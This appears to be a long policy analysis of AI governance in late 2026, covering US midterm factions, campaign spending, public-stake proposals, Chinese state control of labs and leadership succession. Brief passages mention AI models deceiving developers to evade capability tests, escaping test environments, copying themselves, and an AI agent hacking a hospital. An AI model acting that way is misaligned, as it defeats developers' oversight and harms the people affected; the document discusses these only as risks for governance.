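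Events in the spring forced the government to respond, but the people in office had a large influence on how it did so. Just Security's contributor sees no change of heart in the June order, because Trump has governed in other fields through personal discretion and deals with selected companies. A different president might have asked Congress for a law, published the framework or kept the Biden-era rule on model weights. Officials also chose which dangers to test for. The classified tests in the June order measure hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developers.

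Some of the new powers would outlast a change of president more easily than others. A successor could revoke the June order with a signature, and the companies could drop the September accord, which is not legally binding. But the Export Control Reform Act remains in force until Congress changes it, and the precedent set by Lutnick's letter remains unless a court rejects it. The commerce secretary could still try to take a model offline in an evening, whether the next president had been elected on a promise to leave the labs alone or wanted to favour one lab over another.

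## The 2026 midterm elections and the factions in each party

When the midterm elections were held on 3 November 2026, Congress had still passed no law on who may stop a dangerous AI model. Democrats took seven Senate seats from Republicans, in North Carolina, South Carolina, Ohio, Texas, Kansas, Iowa and Maine, and won full control of Congress for the first time since 2023, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). By the next morning, they and allied independents had 54 of 100 Senate seats, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided. They also had 228 of 435 House seats, with 68 undecided, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026).

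The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so the Democrats have to wait 61 days after the election for the powers they won. At a progress multiplier of 10, AI would advance as much in that time as it would in 20 months at the normal rate.

Neither party has a single policy on AI. Each contains several factions, meaning groups with their own aims for AI and some influence over it. Some factions have more in common with a faction in the other party than with the rest of their own party.

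### Republicans: investors, China hawks and populists

In April 2025, the policy researcher Hausenloy (2025) described three camps competing to shape the Trump administration's AI policy. One camp is the technology investors, whom he calls accelerationists. They include Marc Andreessen, his firm Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. He also puts Meta and Nvidia in this camp. The accelerationists want few restrictions and argue that regulation would help China. Hausenloy thought they had the most influence at the time and predicted that once the dangers became obvious, they would accept only superficial safeguards.

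Sacks's reaction to the June 2026 order on model testing fits that prediction. He praised the order because labs could comply "without delaying new model releases" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Washington wants to scrutinize the AI industry*). But the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline ten days after the order, so the investors' preferences did not decide policy for long.

China hawks agree that China must not build superintelligence first but disagree about how to prevent it. Some want to speed up American development, and the most ambitious of them would support a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Others would rather slow China down with export controls and secrecy about training methods. Hausenloy observes that the more officials fear AI itself, the more they lean towards slowing China down. The most fearful might even give up American superintelligence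 in exchange for a verified Chinese promise to do the same.

Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia in November put the hawks at odds with the White House. Representatives John Moolenaar, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford said his return did not remove the national security questions. Senator John Curtis wanted to know which officials had spoken to Nvidia's board. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects their statements along with those of many Democrats.

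The populists distrust technology companies. They include religious conservatives who object to building "machine gods" and workers who fear another wave of job losses like the one that followed globalisation. The broadcasters Tucker Carlson and Steve Bannon have warned about AI. In 2025 this camp had a large audience but little formal power. Hausenloy expected its members to accept more government intervention as AI improved. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has since introduced a bill that would make AI developers and operators liable for more of the harm they cause.

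Trump does not fit fully into any of these camps. After the election he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk, and he opposes binding rules. But he has considered taking shares in the labs, which few of the investors would want.

Some Republicans changed their minds as voters turned against data centres. Governor Greg Abbott had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing new data centre permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that Texas was still issuing some, and the state shut down the automatic system that was doing so. Abbott's election opponent, Gina Hinojosa, repeatedly accused him of halting permits "in name only". Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, made a similar switch during his campaign for the Senate. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro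 and Frazin) reported that both men lost.

### Democrats: standards, corporate power and growth

Many Democrats who work on AI want enforceable safety standards. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, proposes federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts also wants independent experts to test leading models. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, will join Trahan in the House.

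Critics of corporate power think standards would leave too much authority with the companies. Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sides with the Democrats, wants the public to own half of each large AI company and has called for a halt to all AI data centre construction. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, publicly agreed. Senator Elizabeth Warren focuses on taxes, starting with one on large data centres, and would use the money to support workers who lose their jobs to AI.

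The growth-minded moderates want federal rules that do not hold the industry back. Jimmy Panetta of California said after the election that he had concerns about AI but that any law should preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". Ben McAdams of Utah wants federal guardrails and talks about AI's potential to cure cancer as well as its potential to harm children. Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, also speaks of combining regulation with innovation, so the positions of the moderates and the supporters of standards overlap.

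Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, combines ideas from different camps. He argues that companies should not be the only ones making decisions about AI, but his main proposal is an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration.

### The money behind the campaigns

AI companies' disagreement about regulation carried over into campaign finance. Leading the Future, which favours light federal regulation, is a super PAC, so it can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, are among the funders of Public First, which supports stricter rules. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit.

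Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as the two groups together. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported that he put $205 million into Texas to support Paxton. Musk's companies build and operate data centres, but Paxton had turned against data centres by the end of the campaign, so a desire for friendly AI policy does not explain that spending well. Paxton lost to James Talarico, who relied on small donors and wants tighter controls on chip exports.

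Leading the Future's best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in upper Manhattan. The group spent $8 million to defeat him, while Public First spent $15 million to help him.

Leading the Future then lost some of its support because of the victory. Many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's role, which led him to cancel a planned second donation of $25 million, more than the group had spent on the Manhattan race. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again. The race also mobilised people who wanted stricter rules.

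In the general election, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported won, or 85%, with two of its races still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 won, or 59%. Those figures say little about which group was more effective, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The totals do not separate safe seats from contested ones, but an invented split shows how much the mix matters:

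| | Safe seats won | Contested seats won | All seats won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 35 of 36 | 6 of 12 | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Public First | 3 of 3 | 7 of 14 | 10 of 17 (59%) |

In this example, both groups win almost every safe seat and exactly half the contested ones. We can't measure a group's effect from its win rate, because its candidates might have done just as well without its money.

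Winners also don't have to vote as their donors hope. McAdams was among Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, but he favours much stronger guardrails than the group does. The group also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, and Donalds then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose. But a donor can gain from spending on a safe seat even if the money doesn't decide the election, because the member may be more willing to listen to the donor.

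That access is more useful to opponents of regulation than to supporters, because a bill needs the approval of both chambers and usually the president, and opponents can block it at any of these steps. Leading the Future's spokesman noted after the election that AI regulation cannot pass the Senate without 60 votes.

### How much did AI matter to voters?

Polls differ widely on how much AI influenced votes. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. The concern crossed party lines but was stronger among Democrats, 65% of whom rated AI and data centres as crucial or major, compared with 39% of Republicans. However, Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the Republican polling firm Cygnal found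 after the election that AI came last among the things that had driven people's votes, at 1%.

Both results can be right, because a voter can call several issues important, while Cygnal's figure appears to count only the main reason for a vote. Before the election, Wisconsin voters told Marquette pollsters that they strongly opposed data centres but cared more about the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Nationally, the cost of living, corruption and the war with Iran dominated the campaign. Many people blame data centres for higher electricity bills, so it is hard to separate opposition to them from concern about the cost of living.

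Local votes showed stronger opposition. Of 41 local measures on data centres, 40 went against the industry, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. The measures ranged from bans to advisory votes, and more than half were in Ohio. Opposition was probably already strong in the towns that held these votes, so the 40–1 record exaggerates national opposition. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building a data centre in their community.

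These local measures gave voters a direct influence over compute, which they otherwise lack. The new governors of Texas and Georgia, both Democrats, campaigned partly on a moratorium. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030. A state can delay a data centre, but it cannot easily stop a company from building elsewhere or decide how the company uses the chips it already has. A moratorium would therefore affect how much compute is available in a few years more than it would affect who controls a takeoff that begins sooner.

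The election is an early test of a warning that Leicht gave in 2025. He argued that supporters of rapid AI development had allied themselves too closely with Republicans and had mistaken a temporary majority for a lasting mandate. When Democrats returned to power, in the midterms or in 2028, they might impose vengeful rules and reflexively cancel executive orders. AI safety campaigners faced a similar danger, because groups that adopt Republican language may start to sound Republican to Democrats.

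He also thought that fear of losing jobs could help a struggling Democratic Party build a new coalition. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said at a *Newsweek* event that the voters he heard from felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, rather than anger about any one use of AI.

The backlash that Leicht predicted has arrived, but it is less partisan than he expected. Abbott turned against data centres before he lost, Donalds broke with the people who had funded him, and Public First helped a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has proposed evaluating AI for nuclear risks. Some kind of law is therefore more likely to attract votes from both parties, and companies cannot protect themselves just by allying with whichever party is ahead.

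### What the new majority can do

From January, Democrats will set the agenda, chair the committees and be able to subpoena documents and testimony. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and to report incidents of misaligned AI within 48 hours of discovering them. They were in the minority and could not compel the companies to answer, but they will be able to in the new Congress.

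Committees could also demand the administration's unpublished framework for new models, or the full terms on which Anthropic got its models back. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has promised a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia and of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. A company or an official can fight a subpoena in court, and in a takeoff the answer might come too late. But even a slow investigation could discourage private deals by making it likely that the public will eventually learn about them.

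Control of the Senate would give Democrats some influence over who exercises the president's powers over the labs. If Trump wanted to replace Lutnick or Pete Hegseth, a permanent successor would need at least a few Democratic votes. Senators could also use the confirmation hearings to ask a nominee how he would treat the labs, though the administration could use temporary officials instead.

Spending bills are the best way to get AI rules past a president who opposes regulation. Congress has to pass 12 each year to fund the government, and it also passes an annual defence bill. Democrats could add AI rules to any of these, and Trump would have to accept the rules or veto the funding along with them. He has said he expects to become "Mr. Veto" and then "probably make deals", according to NPR.

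Most other laws face two obstacles, the filibuster and the president's veto. A Senate minority can use the filibuster to block a bill unless 60 senators vote to move forward, so with 54 seats, Democrats would need six Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would then need 13 Republican senators, most of whom have little reason to defy a president of their own party.

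When Congress cannot act, the president can still restrict exports, threaten to use the Defense Production Act and ask labs to delay a release, and the companies decide everything else. But an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James told Reuters that people underestimate the chance of a law, and that a crisis might create enough support to overcome the president's opposition (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared new restrictions, though they also worried about the cost of building so much infrastructure.

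### The main bills

Under Cantwell's framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop the safety standards. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, so until January 2029 its leaders would answer to the administration that many Democrats want to investigate. El-Sayed's independent agency might avoid that problem, but it would take longer to create. Other Democrats would require AI companies to get a licence or a federal charter like a bank's. A regulator that could suspend a charter would have far more control over a lab than an auditor who could only publish a critical report.

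Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer when its AI causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. For example, if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the company that built it. Hawley also wants to increase AI companies' liability, so the idea might win Republican votes. Liability gives power to victims and courts instead of an agency, so a president could not easily use it to favour one lab. But courts usually act after the harm has happened, which may be too late if the damage is irreversible.

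Ansari's pause would be much harder to pass. It would divide Democrats, and Trump would almost certainly veto it. According to the National Law Review, bipartisan measures on children's online safety and chip exports have the best chance of passing. It also describes the filibuster as an advantage for the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both of which have supporters in each party. Many other proposals may not become law before the 2028 campaign.

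State laws will matter more in the meantime. The administration has wanted Congress to override them with a single, light set of federal rules. Democrats mostly see federal rules as a minimum that states can add to, so the override is now unlikely. California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will probably keep setting the rules that companies follow in practice. This spreads authority among several states, but none of them can inspect a classified model or negotiate with China.

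### A public stake in the labs

Bernie Sanders has proposed the largest transfer of control. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time tax of half the stock of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. A federal fund would hold the shares and could not sell them. His Senate office estimates the fund's initial value at $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). An annual payment of 5% of that value would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Sanders wants the money to come from the companies' dividends, but Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that he conceded many of them do not make a profit yet.

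Seven commissioners would vote the shares. The president would choose the commissioners from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With exactly half the votes in a company, they could block any proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one without another shareholder's support. If votes moved with the shares, a founder who had 60% of the votes before the tax would have 30% afterwards.

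At some labs, however, ordinary shareholders do not elect most of the board. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors through a special share, and Anthropic's Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Owning half the ordinary stock would not give the commission control of either board unless the law changed those arrangements too. Sanders anticipated part of this problem in his op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, which called for equal government representation on each company's board.

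The plan would let commissioners chosen by elected officials stop a reckless decision at any of the large labs, including those where no shareholder can now overrule the founder. But the same seven people would have votes at every lab. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that antitrust law normally forbids one person from being a director of two competitors, because a shared director makes it easy to coordinate them. The bill prohibits such coordination, but that rule would be hard to enforce on representatives with the same instructions. Coordination could be useful if the labs needed to slow down together, but it would also weaken the rivalry that helps protect against a coup. A president with a friendly Senate could also eventually fill the commission with allies.

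Trump's idea is much less specific. In June he suggested that companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public, and that the public would become "a partner". In an interview published on 1 October, he ruled out nationalising the labs but said he "might" take stakes in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in July. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

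| Proposal | What the public would receive | Who would gain control |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Half the stock of large AI companies | A federal commission with votes in every lab |
| Trump | Undecided; perhaps shares that companies give voluntarily | Nobody formally, if the stake has no votes or board seats |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI | A fund seeded by a 2.5% tax on large companies, payable in shares | Whoever votes the fund's shares |
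| Governor Gavin Newsom of California | Shares owned by individuals and families | Individuals or their fund managers, not the government |
| Senator Ted Cruz of Texas | Individual accounts invested in index or mutual funds | Fund managers, not the government |

Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, sees these proposals as a sign that the parties and the companies are converging. They agree that the public should share in the income, but not on whether it should have a say in the decisions. Altman met Sanders in June and supported the general idea, but thought a 50% public stake was too much. According to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, even Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the models for Sanders's proposal, limits itself to 10% of any listed company.

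The administration's existing investments suggest what a Trump partnership might look like. By October it had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, worth about $30 billion, and analysts consider the legal authority for some of them untested, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The best known deal gave the government nearly 10% of the chip maker Intel but no board seats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put any AI shares into investment accounts for children, while Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund.

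A passive stake would leave the chief executives in charge, but it could still change how the government treats them. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, reports critics' concern that the state would be both a shareholder and a regulator. Officials deciding whether to delay a model would know that a delay could reduce the value of the public's shares, and they would have a reason to go easier on a lab the government partly owned than on its rivals. The sums can be large, as with the Intel stake, which was worth as much as $61 billion at its peak and then lost about a third of that in a few weeks.

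## Who controls AI development in China

American politicians are still arguing about whether the state should own part of the labs or be able to block their models, while China's Communist Party already has most of these powers. It decides which models the public may use, it can stop a founder from selling a company abroad or leaving the country, and no independent court or opposition party can overrule it. But private companies still build most of the leading models and rely heavily on chips designed in the United States.

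### The labs and their owners

| Lab and main models | Who owns or controls it | Known link with the state |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Public shareholders, though a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | A state fund owns 1% of a media subsidiary |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | Its founders, staff and mostly foreign investors | A state body owns 1% of a Chinese subsidiary and chose one of its directors |
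| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | The national AI fund owns a small stake with votes |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Its founders, led by Yang Zhilin, and investors including Alibaba | No controlling state shareholder |
| Z.ai (GLM) | Its founders, from Tsinghua University, and public shareholders | Several city governments' funds have invested |

Liang held nearly 90% of DeepSeek before it first took outside money in June 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most of the new investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, and they cannot sell for five years. Only the national AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports. The fund had considered leading the round but put in about $150 million,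 which buys at most 0.3% of a company worth more than $50 billion.

Liang could therefore keep the state's formal stake very small. He may have had less freedom to do so in October, when some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a second round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. But shareholdings are a poor guide to the party's influence. Regulators needed no votes on the board of the payments company Ant Group to halt its share sale in November 2020, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech.

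### How the party reaches into private companies

The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and the law requires companies to provide the conditions it needs to operate. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In private companies, the party organisation's formal job is to supervise compliance with the law and promote party policy. Its presence in a private lab gives officials a channel into the lab, but normally no right to choose its research.

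Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's leader, chairs its commission on cyberspace, whose office is also the national internet regulator. Another party commission, created in 2023 and reportedly led by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology. The National Development and Reform Commission plans investment and led the security review of one important foreign takeover. The industry, science and commerce ministries also make AI policy.

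These officials may have different priorities from the labs. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building artificial general intelligence, but that policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and machines that work in the physical world. The government could therefore have considerable authority over a lab that automates its research and still be slow to notice what the lab has achieved.

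The internet regulator exercises control mainly when a model is released. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to register their algorithms and complete security assessments, and their chatbots' answers must reflect "core socialist values". Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes a disagreement about how strict this is. The legal scholar Angela Zhang reports that many companies only have to file their assessments locally. Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, found that officials accepted a registration only once the model satisfied them, which makes registration work like a licence. On either account, the rules cover public services but not a lab's internal use of its models.

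The state has also tightened control over the people who build the models. In May 2026, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, must now get approval before travelling abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that officials consider a person's importance to the country, as well as rank, when choosing whom to restrict. From 15 September, new rules let the authorities impose exit bans on people they consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). By the end of that month, the spouses and children of some executives needed permission even for a short holiday abroad, according to 吳 (2026), *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*.

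These limits weaken one of the checks that worked at OpenAI in 2023, when employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft. Chinese researchers can still move to another Chinese lab, but the same government supervises it. The restrictions could also backfire if ambitious engineers decide to leave China early in their careers, before anyone puts them on the list.

Owners have lost some freedom as well. In December 2025, Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Manus had moved from China to Singapore, but Beijing still made Meta undo the purchase. Beijing also reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during its investigation.

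### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- It took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train.
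- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the first threshold. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, passed the second. The third gives officials the most discretion, because rankings often differ and a high place on one of them might be enough to meet it.

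The draft would ban some exports outright, including AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying itself, according to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Models trained on the most sensitive national data would also have to stay in China. These rules cover only exports, so they would not stop a Chinese lab from developing the same abilities at home.

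Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and apps. Running a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company that owned the servers might get an automatic licence, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A sale that gave foreigners control of the technology would also need a licence, so the government could block another deal like Manus without relying on an investment review.

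Open-weight releases are harder to control because they are irreversible and the draft export controls exempt technology that is already public. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the commerce ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source work. ChinaTalk notes that labs have a reason to release their largest models before the rules are final. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* concludes that Beijing is showing it could cut off the supply of open models, without signalling that it has decided to.

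Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, even if a transaction was under way when the requirement began. The registration form covers exports made without a contract, which may include publishing a model. Registration lets officials see what the labs are about to share before the government has decided how much to restrict.

### Chips, power and the compute gap

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its buildings could use, then worked out how many chips they probably held. The campus had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips in operation, each with roughly 0.76 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100:

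105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

Including some older chips brings the estimate for the campus to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

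China spreads its chips more widely to some extent, so comparing two sites could mislead. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that more than 30 cities were building AI computing centres, with government encouragement and subsidies. But national figures also show a large gap. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that Chinese companies have access to a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Colossus 2 alone has about a quarter of that.

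By the same estimate, about 1 million of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents are outside Beijing's control, in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. The institute expected that remote use to grow to 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, or nearly a third, and about 65% of the total to come from American-designed chips. The American rule of 16 November on remote access threatens the growth in remote use. American officials can therefore take compute away from a Chinese lab that Beijing wants to support.

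Beijing is trying to end this dependence, even if that means having less compute for now. Regulators have told new data centres that receive state money to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026). President Trump has said that Beijing also refuses to let companies buy Nvidia's H200. Huawei cannot fill the gap. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that it lacked the capacity to meet demand even within China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Tom's Hardware).

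The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. As long as Huawei's chips are scarce, any official with influence over who gets them has great power over the labs.

Electricity gives officials less leverage because China has so much of it. State companies run the grid, and the country generated 2.4 times as much power as the United States in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. Spare power can't be used to train models without chips, and Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* against mistaking such resources for useful AI capability.

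Local governments have wasted some of China's chips. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Xi warned provinces against reckless spending on AI, and that the authorities had begun to sell unused computing capacity.

In an emergency, Beijing could order companies and cities to pool their computing power. The 3.6 million H100-equivalents inside China would be about twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. They would be hard to combine for one training run because the chips are of different makes and spread across many sites. But thousands of AI systems doing research can work in separate data centres, so this would matter less once AI did most of the research. The government has some experience of coordinating labs. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes how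 the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab brings organisations together to train models, but expects tension between state direction and companies that compete for customers.

### What China's leaders have said about losing control

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on 17 July 2026. He asked how people could get along with "thinking machines" and how to keep them safe when algorithms take part in decisions (ECNS, *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges*, 2026). He said AI must always remain under human control and called for laws, technical warning systems and emergency plans (ul Khaliq, *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows*, 2026). He also announced a new Shanghai-based international AI organisation with 29 member countries.

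Three weeks earlier, Premier Li Qiang had warned more bluntly of growing "risks of losing control of technology" and of serious consequences if governance failed to keep up, according to ARY News' *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody should drive fast without reliable brakes.

These speeches are limited evidence that some Chinese officials take rogue AI seriously. Officials have long used "controllable" for technology that foreigners cannot cut off, and they would also consider a chatbot that criticises the party out of control. The proposed export bans are better evidence, since they name self-copying and escape from test environments. But no Chinese leader has publicly ordered a lab to slow down. The speeches suggest that Beijing might listen to a proposal for mutual limits, but they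 do not show that it would accept one.

### A change of leader without an election

The party holds a congress every five years, and the next is due in 2027. Its delegates elect the Central Committee, which then formally chooses the party's general secretary and its small top leadership body, the Politburo Standing Committee. In practice, senior leaders secretly settle the main appointments beforehand. Xi will be 74 at the 2027 congress. He can stay on if he keeps enough support, because the party post has no term limit and the legislature removed the limit on the presidency in 2018.

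Nobody is in the position that Xi was in before he took over. He joined the Standing Committee in 2007, became vice president in 2008 and was made a vice chairman of the body that commands the armed forces in 2010, two years before he became party leader. A similar promotion at the 2027 congress would be the clearest sign of a successor. Without one, the succession would probably remain unsettled until 2032, when Xi would be 79.

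Rulers have a reason to leave the succession open. An heir gives ambitious officials someone else to support, and may not want to wait. But if there is no heir, several people may prepare to fight for the job. The political scientist John Herz described this dilemma in 1952, and scholars now call it the crown prince problem. Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found in *Countering Coups* (2017) that dictatorships with rules for succession faced fewer coup attempts, partly because the rules gave elites a reason to be patient.

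*When Dictators Die* (Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) found that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. A Chinese succession would therefore probably leave the party in charge of the labs, but it could change who within the party gives the orders. Mao Zedong died on 9 September 1976, and his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, had four of his main rivals arrested within a month. Deng Xiaoping had taken effective control from Hua by the end of 1978, and the party stayed in power but radically changed its economic policy.

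China has formal rules for a sudden vacancy, but they do not identify the next person in charge. The vice president would become president, a largely ceremonial post. The Central Committee would have to elect a new general secretary, and no deputy automatically takes over in the meantime. Command of the armed forces is a separate post. Even in the planned handover that began in 2002, Jiang Zemin kept the party's top military post for almost two years after Hu Jintao became party leader. At a progress multiplier of 10, AI would make about 18 years of progress in that time.

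A rough calculation shows how the danger differs from that of a scheduled election. If a leader has an annual chance *p* of dying, the chance of a death within *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If Xi's chance of dying in a given year is 3%, roughly the death rate for men in their mid-seventies in rich countries, his chance of dying is about 14% over five years but only 3% during a one-year takeoff. A one-year takeoff that began at a random time would have a 25% chance of including an American presidential inauguration, although some presidents are inaugurated for a second term. The possibility of a planned handover or a move against Xi by his colleagues raises the Chinese figure, but a change of leader during a one-year takeoff still looks less likely in China than in the United States.

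If China's leadership changed during a takeoff, the disruption could be much worse than in the United States. Americans know the date of an inauguration years ahead, and if a president dies, the vice president takes over at once with full command of the armed forces. In China, contenders might spend weeks securing the support of the army, the security services and the party's elders, and a contender who controlled the strongest AI could use it against the others. Meanwhile, lab leaders would not know whose instructions would still count a month later.

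Fewer handovers also mean fewer chances to replace a leader who is making a mistake. Public pressure can sometimes get a leader to reverse a bad policy. China kept its strict Covid controls for almost three years and dropped most of them within weeks of the protests of November 2022. But in a takeoff, people outside the labs may not know there is anything to protest.

Foreign governments would also have trouble knowing who was in charge during a contested succession. In October 2026, China and the United States were making progress on a system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. An American official could send such a warning without knowing who in Beijing had the authority to shut a model down.

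## Presidential handovers during urgent technology programmes in 1945, 1952 and 2020

American law, unlike China's, makes it immediately clear who succeeds a president. But a new president may know little about a secret programme and may take office after the most important decisions have been made. The United States changed presidents while it was building the atomic bomb in 1945, soon after it first tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and while it was starting to distribute Covid vaccines in the winter of 2020–21.

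### Truman and the atomic bomb, 1945

When Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, Harry Truman had been vice president for 82 days and knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb. As a senator investigating military spending, he had come across one of the project's plants, but the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had persuaded him not to look into it. On the evening Truman took office, Stimson told him only that the country was developing an enormously powerful explosive.

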